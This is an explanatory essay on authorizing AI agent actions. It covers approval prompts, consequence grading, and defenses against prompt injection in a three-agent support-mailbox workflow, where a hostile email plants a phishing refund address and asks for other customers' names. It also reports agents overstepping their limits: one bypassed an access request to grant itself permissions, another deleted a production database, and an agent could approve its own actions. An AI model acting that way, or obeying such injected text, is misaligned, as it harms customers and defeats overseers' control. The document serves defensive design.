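If a user clicks "Allow" on a prompt that reads "Reply to the supplier?", she has approved a goal, but the agent still decides what to write and whom to copy in. For a meaningful approval, the prompt has to show her the exact recipient, content and effect. The approval covers only the version she saw, it expires, and the agent cannot grant it to itself.

*Authorization you build*, a UT Austin lecture on building agents, describes a sequence that meets these conditions. One of its examples is a tool that publishes a make-up quiz for a student.

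1. **Prepare.** The agent writes down exactly what it proposes: the course, the quiz, the student, and the opening and closing times. It also lists the conditions that must hold, such as that nobody has attempted the quiz yet. Nothing happens to the quiz at this stage.
2. **Bind.** Ordinary code computes a digest of the proposal, a short string that changes if any detail changes. The proposal contains a digest of the questions too, so editing a question also changes the result.
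3. **Approve.** The lecturer reads the proposal and accepts it. The software records who she is, the digest, an expiry time 15 minutes later, and a random number that it will accept only once.
4. **Verify unchanged.** Just before publishing, the software computes the digest again and checks the expiry time, the random number and the conditions. If someone has edited a question or the student has already started the quiz, it stops, and the agent has to prepare a new proposal.
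5. **Execute.** The software publishes the quiz and saves a receipt that records the approval it used and what the course system showed afterwards. The agent's own report doesn't count as evidence that the action succeeded.

The single-use number stops the agent from publishing the quiz twice on one approval. The approval also has an expiry time because circumstances can change in ways the listed conditions don't cover. Fifteen minutes suits a lecturer at her desk, but a draft that waits overnight needs a longer limit and more thorough checks before it goes out. If the lecturer is away, the proposal waits, because the software never counts a lack of response as approval.

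The software also has to verify that a person gave the approval, because an agent that controls the user's browser may be able to click "Approve" itself. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, product manager Vivek Vuppala recommends that riskier approvals require something the agent can't produce, such as a tap on a passkey (a login credential stored on the user's device) or a biometric check.

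Vuppala's agent could file requests for access to company data. When a tester mentioned that the data's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the agent skipped the request and tried to grant the access directly, even though nobody had attacked it. In Vuppala's design, the application blocks this because only a separate service can change permissions. That service reads the details from the approved record rather than from the agent. Before making the change, it also checks that the employee is still eligible and that the approver still has authority over the data.

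The digest guarantees that the software carries out what the lecturer approved, but she may have approved the wrong thing. She can't read the questions from a digest, so the approval screen has to display them in full. Even then, the final action may look harmless because the problem lies in an earlier step.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. A hostile note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice data into `report.csv` and then ask permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the user can spot the problem only if she knows what went into the file.

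They tested four approval screens with 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions. Half the requests broke the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
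| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last screen's advantage over the log might be due to chance, since only 20 people used each screen. The better screens also took about twice as long to read as the short description, so reviewers' time is again a problem. In ordinary work, where far fewer than half the requests are unsafe, people would probably be less alert than these volunteers.

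### The dispute over constant human involvement

Two US officials disagreed about human oversight at a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026 (MeriTalk, 2026). Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at Customs and Border Protection, said that the human "has always to be in the loop". Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Department of Agriculture, questioned whether agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given cutbacks and limited contract support. He would let the tools do the work and report back, but restrict their privileges and monitor them continuously.

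Rojas and Phogat may disagree less than they seem to, because "in the loop" has several meanings. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a person "in the loop", who approves each decision, from one "on the loop", who watches and intervenes in exceptional cases, and one "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews overall performance. Rojas's proposal is close to "on the loop". Phogat may have meant that a person should approve every action, or only that someone should always be responsible for the agent's work.

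If he meant every action, the evidence supports Rojas. In Anthropic's experiment, a person reviewed every command, and most dangerous commands still got through. Like the company with 8 reviewer-hours, an understaffed agency would have to choose between a growing backlog and hurried checks.

But monitoring can be too late. An agent deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds, so someone watching a dashboard would have seen the deletion only after it had happened. Phogat also stressed that personal and law-enforcement data must not leave agency networks. No one can recall such data after a leak, so approval beforehand is worth the delay in this case.

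### Grading actions by consequence

A middle course is to grade each action by how easily someone can reverse it and how far its effects reach. UT Austin's lecture proposes five grades:

| Effect | Examples | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Read code, inspect logs | Automatic, with limited credentials |
| Local and reversible | Edit a working copy, run tests | Automatic, with a record of the changes |
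| Shared and reversible | Open a draft pull request | Notify someone |
| External and consequential | Send an email, publish grades, release software | A person approves the exact action |
| Irreversible or destructive | Delete data, replace a master key | Two people, or an emergency procedure |

Suppose 20 of the illustrative company's 120 daily items are serious, such as payments or public announcements, and the other 100 are minor and easy to reverse. Reviewers could spend 12 minutes on each serious item, which would take 4 hours. In the remaining 4 hours, they could check 40 randomly chosen minor items at 6 minutes each, and the other 60 would go live unchecked.

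If 5% of both kinds are faulty, there is one serious fault and five minor ones a day. Assume that reviewers catch 80% of faults when they have at least 6 minutes and 50% when they have 4. Checking everything in a hurry lets through 0.5 serious faults and 2.5 minor ones a day. Grading lets through 0.2 serious faults and 3.4 minor ones. Grading therefore lets more faults through in total, 3.6 against 3. If a serious fault costs *k* times as much as a minor one, grading is cheaper when

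*0.2k + 3.4 < 0.5k + 2.5,*

that is, when *k* is greater than 3. A wrong payment usually costs far more than three times as much as a typing error on a web page, so grading makes sense for this company. It would make less sense for a team whose items all matter about equally.

Random checks help reviewers estimate how often the agent makes mistakes and notice when a new model or prompt makes it worse. They are poor protection against an attacker, who may need only one success. A hostile change that passes as minor has a 40% chance of being sampled and, if sampled, an 80% chance of being caught, so reviewers stop it only 32% of the time. Automatic limits must therefore keep the damage an unchecked item can do small.

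Grading an action wrongly can remove a check that was needed. The PocketOS deletion would have been reversible through Railway's website but not through its API, and closing a public pull request doesn't take back private data that people have already copied. Hossain and colleagues' invoice example is harder to grade, because copying data into a file is local and reversible, sending a report to the auditor is expected, and the two steps break the user's instructions only when combined.

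Developers also cannot rely on a model to assign the grades. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, built a program that used a language model to sort tools by consequence, such as spending or deleting. In a simulation where the user forbade one category at a time, the program failed to stop 14% of the tools in the forbidden category. For an agent with a fixed role, it is safer for a developer to grade each operation by hand and treat anything ungraded as serious.

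Yan also tested whether ordinary users could do the grading themselves. 113 people who didn't work in software supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group had to approve or reject every action. In another, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the user. The third group chose in advance whether to allow, ask about or never permit each of four kinds of consequence.

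| Method | Requests shown to the user | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| User approves every action | 18 | 59.6% |
| Model refers some actions to the user | 10 | 53.9% |
| User sets rules in advance | 10.9 on average | 39.6% |

People who saw every action still approved about 40% of the unrequested ones. Some of these approvals were sensible, such as the call to the airport to confirm the flight, which nearly everyone accepted. The rules did worst because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. People who strongly objected to an action could have chosen "never", so those who still saw the request may have been more willing to accept it. But the group as a whole blocked less, and fewer requests did not make people more careful in either of the other two groups. The experiment may have been too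 short for fatigue to matter much, since it involved only 18 actions in about ten minutes.

The results for automatic grading are better when the software can block an action itself. Hossain and colleagues used a program that tracked where each file's contents came from and blocked actions that broke the user's instructions or that it couldn't assess. In one set of 120 simulated attacks, the number of successful attacks fell from 52 to 6, while the agent completed 100 legitimate tasks instead of 104. They suggest sending the actions the program can't assess to a person, with a note of what information is missing, which would leave the reviewer with a few difficult decisions instead of many easy ones.

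Anthropic's classifier follows a similar approach, and after improvements it still missed 7% of synthetic attacks by the testing company Apollo Research. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. A team could begin by reviewing every action, then move a type of action to random checks once the agent has a good record on it. The team should return to full review whenever the model, the prompt or the agent's permissions change, because the old record no longer describes the agent in use.

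## Combining the three roles in one workflow

Suppose a company that sells kitchen appliances gets about 100 emails a day in its support mailbox. Each morning, a reader agent summarises the complaints. A drafter uses the summary to prepare replies, and a submitter uses it to propose corrections to the public help page. The company uses Gmail and keeps the help page in a private GitHub repository. Ordinary software runs the three agents in this order.

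| | Reader | Drafter | Submitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Fetch a message | Fetch a conversation, look up an order, save a draft reply | Read the help page, open a pull request |
| Scopes | `gmail.readonly` | `gmail.readonly` and `gmail.compose`, held by an intermediary with no send function; read access to orders | Write access to one repository with a protected main branch |
| Data range | Yesterday's inbox | The conversation, that customer's orders and the summary | The summary and the help page |
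| Outbound channels | None; the summary appears as plain text | None until an employee sends the reply | None until the editor merges the change |
| Approver | Nobody | A support employee | The help page's editor |

Each agent has close to the smallest grant that covers its job, and nothing leaves the company without a person's approval.

### A hostile message in the mailbox

An attacker writes in, posing as a customer waiting for a refund. The attacker claims that refunds have moved to a new web address, that the support manager has confirmed this, and that all replies and the help page should give the address. The address leads to a page that collects card details. The attacker also asks for the names of everyone else who has complained.

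The reader may follow these instructions, but it has no tool for sending the names to the attacker. It can still copy the names into the summary, because yesterday's other complaints are in the same prompt. It can also write that several customers have found an outdated refund address on the help page, and give the attacker's address as the correct one. Nobody approves the summary before the other agents read it.

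The summary comes from the company's own software, so the drafter has no grounds to reject it. It may put the false address in its replies to twenty customers awaiting refunds, and the list of names in its reply to the attacker. It can't send any of these replies. An employee would probably notice a list of strangers' names, but a refund address looks normal, and its repetition in twenty drafts may make it look more reliable.

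The submitter never reads the mailbox, yet it can open a pull request that would put the attacker's address on the help page. It can't merge the request. The editor sees one changed line and a note that customers reported an error. If she accepts the change, every visitor to the page will see the attacker's address.

### Why safe parts can make an unsafe whole

The reader has private data and reads untrusted content, but has no outbound channel. Its summary goes to the submitter, which can't access the mailbox but can propose text for a public page. Together, the two agents have all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta. Checking each agent's scopes separately would not reveal this.

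Surapani and colleagues distinguish two records that a company needs to judge such a workflow: a delegation graph, which shows who gave each agent its authority, and a provenance graph, which shows where the information came from. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) recommends making every agent's authority traceable to a human grant. The submitter would meet this requirement because the company gave it the right to propose changes, but only the provenance graph would show that the new address came from a stranger.

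A filter on incoming mail doesn't inspect the messages agents send each other. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports that attacks through these messages succeeded 31% of the time in a test system with six agents. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) demonstrates the problem in a smart home, where a search agent that reads a hostile page can get a smart lock agent to misuse the locks.

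An independent check on the final action can contain some of this damage. In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) tested a workflow in which a Researcher summarises documents, a Validator approves or rejects a task, and an Executor carries it out on a set of email records. The check combined a signed approval with a separate policy listing the permitted actions. They ran 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe, three times for each attack.

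In one attack, the researchers replaced the Validator with a program that forged approvals. The check blocked every unsafe task, all of which went ahead without it. The experiment measured whether the check could contain a compromised Validator, not how often an attacker could compromise one. In a smaller test, signed approvals alone stopped no unsafe tasks when the attacker had the signing key, while the policy alone stopped all of them.

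The other attack put a forged approval in a document that the Researcher summarised. The Validator approved no unsafe tasks, but the forged approval led it to block 49% to 59% of the legitimate ones. Adding a model that removed claims of approval from the summary cut this false blocking from 49.1% to 7.4%. The Validator then approved about 4% of the unsafe tasks, but the policy stopped all of them.

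In the support workflow, a policy like this would stop the submitter from deleting the help page, but not from adding the false refund address, because correcting details on the page is the submitter's job.

Planning the steps in advance has a similar limit. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) recommends choosing the steps before any agent reads outside content, and giving each step only the tools it needs. The support workflow already does this, so a hostile message can't add a step that pays out a refund. But the paper acknowledges that an attacker's text can still pass through the planned steps as data, for example from a web page into an email to the chief executive.

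### Passing categories instead of text

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to restrict what one agent can pass to another. A quarantined agent reads the untrusted text and fills in a form for a privileged agent, and only the privileged agent can choose actions. The form accepts only whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a list written by the developer. Lists of values have a maximum length, because an attacker could otherwise encode a message in a long series of numbers.

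In the support workflow, the reader could record each complaint's product number, the relevant section of the help page, and a problem type such as "missing" or "out of date". The submitter would then receive records showing that eleven customers consider the refund section out of date, but no field could hold the attacker's address. The submitter would have to look up the correct address in the company's own refund policy, and if the policy matched the help page, there would be nothing to correct.

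Jacob and colleagues built three agents with this restriction and compared them with ordinary versions.

| Agent | What the untrusted text became | Successful attacks, without and with the restriction | Tasks completed, without and with the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | Two scores for each product review | 31.7% and 0% | 21.8% and 22.4% |
| Calendar scheduling | A list of possible meeting times | 63.0% and 0% | 90.0% and 91.0% |
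| Bug fixing | The type of bug, with file and line numbers | 98.9% and 0% | 68.3% and 45.0% |

The calendar agent is the most similar to the support mailbox. It negotiated a meeting by email, and the attacker replied by asking for the user's whole calendar. The ordinary agent leaked private details in 63% of the conversations. In the restricted version, the agent with calendar access received only time slots, so the attacker's request never reached it.

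The zeros are weaker evidence than they look, because each case used only one prepared hostile text. The design is a stronger argument, because none of the permitted values can hold an instruction. For this to work, the software has to reject any form with an extra field or free text.

In the bug-fixing case, the agent solved far fewer problems with this design, which Jacob and colleagues attribute to the importance of the written description in a bug report. The help page would have the same difficulty with a complaint such as "the diagram shows the lid upside down". The software could show the customer's words to the editor without passing them to the submitter, but the editor would have to write that correction herself. The developer also has to design the form, which took considerable testing in the bug-fixing case.

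An attacker can also lie within the permitted categories. Fifty fake complaints could make the refund section look like the most urgent problem on the page. Jacob and colleagues say their method doesn't prevent such deception. But their shopping agent used the median review score, which a single review can barely change. The company could count at most one complaint from each customer with a real order.

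The drafter needs more than categories because it has to know what the customer wrote. It can read that customer's conversation directly and receive only categories and counts from the reader about other complaints. The attacker's message would then affect only the reply to the attacker, but the drafter would lose useful details from the other complaints, such as a repair that had worked for someone else.

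### Limiting the receiver to the sender's rights

Another remedy is to let the text through but reduce what the receiving agent may do after reading it. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, propose a strict version. Let *I(a)* be the set of users and agents whose information influenced an action *a*, and let *P(u, a)* mean that *u* has permission to perform it. The system allows the action only if it knows who is in *I(a)*, the set isn't empty, and

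*P(u, a) holds for every u in I(a).*

In one example, Ava asks an agent to update a customer record with a status from Ben's report. Ben's report influences the update, so the agent may proceed only if both Ava and Ben have permission to update the record.

The rule depends on who wrote the information because an attacker can send the same words as the finance manager, such as "the refund address has changed". A filter that checks only the text has to treat both messages alike, so it either lets the attacker's through or blocks the manager's. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that no fixed rule based only on the text and the user's request can guarantee that unauthorised actions never go ahead.

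In the support workflow, customers have no permission to change the company's repository, so the rule would block the attacker's pull request, but also every helpful correction based on a complaint. The editor's consent would not lift the block, because *Conflux* treats consent as a separate check that adds no authority. The company could give customers the right to propose changes, but the attacker would have that right too, and stopping the attack would again depend on the editor.

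Limiting rights in this way suits the drafter better. A customer may see only her own orders, so a drafter answering her needs no wider access. A hostile message could not make it look up another customer's address. But the drafter could not check whether a neighbour had received her parcel by mistake, so an employee would have to do that.

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that their rule prevents an agent from exceeding the rights of anyone who influenced it, provided that the system records every influence. That condition is hard to meet for a summary of 100 emails. They don't claim to know how much useful work agents could still do under the rule, and their tests on the AgentDojo benchmark covered only reading. Nobody has yet measured how well the method works when an agent changes something.

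### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is easier to apply. It says that, within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

A new session starts with a fresh context window, so the model no longer has the earlier text in its input. If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta requires supervision, such as human approval. Property C is broader than the outbound channel in the lethal trifecta because it also covers changes that send no data out.

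Meta's example is an email assistant that attackers could use to forward private messages. Letting the agent read mail only from trusted senders makes no sense for a support mailbox. If it had no access to customer records, it couldn't tell customers where their parcels are. The remaining option is to restrict sending, so that the agent writes only to trusted recipients or a person checks each message before it goes out. The company's drafter already works this way.

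The rule can make a workflow with several agents look safer than it is. The reader has A and B. The submitter starts a new session, and a developer who treats the summary as trusted company data might count only B and C for the submitter. Both agents would pass, although the attacker's text had reached the submitter. The developer has to assign A and B according to the data each agent reads. If the summary contains text from strangers and customers' personal details, any agent that reads it has both A and B.

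Meta doesn't report any tests of the rule. It says that meeting the rule is not enough to prevent mistakes, excessive permissions or misinformation in an agent's answer, and that a user may blindly confirm a warning. The attack on the help page relies on two of these problems, misinformation and a careless approval.

### Analysing the permissions before the agents run

Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, offers a way to look for dangerous combinations while designing a workflow. The method places everything the agents can use on a chart of the company, with departments below the company and resources below the departments. It then calculates a distance between any two actions *a* and *b* on different resources:

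*d(a, b) = F · 2^−(2D + 1).*

*D* is the number of levels between the top of the chart and the smallest unit that contains both resources. *F* is a factor from 1 to 2 that rises with the resources' sensitivity. Suppose *F* is 1.5 in both of the following examples. The complaint summary belongs to customer service and the help page to the web department, so the smallest unit that contains both is the whole company. *D* is therefore 0 and the distance is 0.75. The summary and the order records both belong to customer service, so *D* is 1 and the distance is 0.1875.

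The next step is to draw an arrow from each agent to any agent it can influence. The reader gets an arrow to the submitter if the submitter can read something the reader writes and the largest distance between what the reader can write and what the submitter can read is at least a set threshold. Agents that exchange messages directly get arrows in both directions. In Parisel's example, where the threshold is about 0.22, the reader has an arrow to the submitter but not to the drafter.

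The company then has to authorise every arrow explicitly. It also limits how far apart an agent's possible actions may be, counting the actions of any other agent it can influence. Finally, it looks for combinations that defeat its other rules, such as an agent that can influence whoever approves its access. If the company had declared that customer data and the public website must stay separate, the analysis would flag the link between the reader and the submitter.

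The link to the drafter has no arrow because it stays within one department and so scores low, even though it can carry a false refund address to twenty customers. The distance also doesn't depend on what an agent does to a resource, so reading a file and deleting it have a distance of zero. If the chart lists drafting and sending under the same mailbox, giving the drafter the right to send would not change its score.

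Parisel supports the theory with mathematical proofs and one invented company with ten agents, built to show several kinds of problem. The company has no unauthorised arrows and no areas that must stay separate, so it doesn't illustrate the rule that would flag the reader's link to the submitter. The proofs show that the distances and warnings behave consistently, but not how many dangerous combinations the method would miss in a real company or how many harmless ones it would flag. For three agents, the simplest and most useful part of the method is drawing an arrow wherever one agent can read what another writes, then working out what a hostile message could do along each path.

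### Asking for more rights midway

A chart drawn in advance doesn't cover rights that an agent requests during a task. For example, the submitter might find that the delivery page repeats an error from the help page, and ask for permission to change the delivery page too. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a system for such requests. Each agent has a small set of permanent rights, called its baseline. It can borrow others from a range set by its owner, but a ceiling prevents it from ever holding certain combinations.

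Borrowed rights expire automatically and use up a budget that refills over time. The agent's planner, the model that chooses its actions, sees the price of each right before asking for it. The cost per minute is

*s · Σ (h · w), over all borrowed rights.*

The weight *w* reflects the power of the right. In their example, reading has a weight of 1, writing 3 and administration 9. The factor *h* rises when the agent makes repeated requests, and the multiplier *s* rises as the session gets closer to a forbidden combination. If the Rule of Two is the ceiling, *s* is 1.5 when the session has one of the three properties and 3 when it has two. The system refuses any request that would add the third.

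Suppose the submitter has read customers' complaints and asks for write access to the delivery page. The session would then have both untrusted input and the power to make changes, so the access would use *3 × 3 = 9* units of the budget a minute, or 180 for the maximum of 20 minutes. If a hostile complaint then leads the submitter to request the order records, the system refuses, however much of the budget remains. It would still refuse after the write access expired, because the session keeps both properties until the software discards its context.

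Parkinson and colleagues illustrate the idea with a simulated coding agent. They chose the numbers to make the behaviour visible and say that the simulation is not an empirical result. When the planner read the code first and borrowed write access only for the repair, the task used 93 units of its budget. Requesting read and write access together for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240. In a simulated attack, the agent gained access to eight private repositories before its budget ran out, but the ceiling stopped it from publishing their contents.

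It remains unclear whether the prices would change how real models behave. A model might save units by leaving a task unfinished, and an attacker could drain the budget to stop legitimate work. A budget limits how long an agent holds a right, but a leak may take only seconds. Parkinson and colleagues therefore recommend the ceiling, or approval for each use, for any right whose misuse is irreversible.

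The ceiling also blocks some legitimate work. If the submitter needs order records to correct the delivery page, the owner must approve an exception, or another session must pass on the necessary facts in a safe form, such as fixed categories.

### Rights that outlive a pilot

Suppose the company tested the drafter for two months and gave it access to five years of old mail so that staff could compare its replies with past ones. The company kept using the drafter after the pilot, but nobody removed that access. A hostile message could now expose far more private data than the drafter needs for its job. Excess permissions are common in automated systems. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed.

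The simplest remedy is to set an end date when granting the access. On that date the pilot's tokens stop working, and someone has to request new ones for regular use. This may interrupt a successful pilot for a day, but it makes someone list what the permanent job needs. The company should also delete any copies of old mail made for the pilot, because the agent may still be able to read them after its tokens expire.

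For agents in regular use, Parkinson and colleagues propose reviewing the log of borrowed rights. If an agent has borrowed the same right in most of its recent tasks, the system suggests adding it to the baseline. Like Oso, they would remove rights that go unused. The owner decides in both cases, because a right that an agent uses often may still be unsafe for it to hold permanently. For example, the drafter may need access to invoices every day, but it may be safer to borrow that access for one conversation at a time.

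Before giving one agent in a joined workflow a new permission, the owner also has to consider how it affects the other agents. If the reader can open attachments, for example, an attacker could hide instructions in a PDF and reach the submitter through the summary, even though the reader still can't send anything. Whenever an agent gains a permission, the company should again trace a hostile message through the whole workflow.

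### Moving the drafter from drafting to sending

After several months, the support staff may find that they send nearly every draft unchanged and ask why they still have to click "send". There is a reasonable case for letting the drafter send replies itself. A customer who writes at night could get a tracking number in seconds instead of waiting until morning, and the staff could spend the time they save on difficult complaints. If they have stopped reading routine drafts closely, their approval may catch few errors anyway.

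A record of good work is weaker evidence than it seems, however. Suppose employees find no faults in 600 drafts. If each draft has a probability *p* of being faulty, independently of the others, the chance of such a record is

*(1 − p)⁶⁰⁰.*

This is still about 5% when *p* is 0.5%, so the record is compatible with one faulty reply in 200. At 100 replies a day, that would be one fault every two days. If the employees notice only half of all faults, the true rate could be twice as high, or about one a day.

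The record also covers only the kinds of message that arrived. If none of the 600 was an attack, the record is no evidence of how the drafter would respond to one. The company should send hostile test messages, but a real attacker can keep trying new wording. If the drafter could send, it would also have all three of Meta's properties, since it already reads strangers' mail and customer records. By Meta's rule, it should not then work without supervision, however good its record.

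The case against promotion is therefore stronger for the drafter as a whole, but it doesn't apply equally to every reply. For a question about a parcel, the drafter could choose "order status" from a list. Ordinary software would then add the tracking number to a standard reply and send it to the email address on the customer's account. Because the drafter wouldn't write the text or choose the recipient, a hostile message could at worst trigger an unnecessary update to the right customer. Only the software would have permission to send.

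A good record justifies automating this kind of reply, because it shows that the agent usually picks the right category and the damage from a wrong choice is small. Replies that promise money, admit fault or contain text written by the model should stay in the Drafts folder. The company should also decide in advance what would end automatic sending, such as one message to the wrong customer or a rise in wrong categories. Any support employee should be able to switch it off, and the replies would then wait as drafts again.
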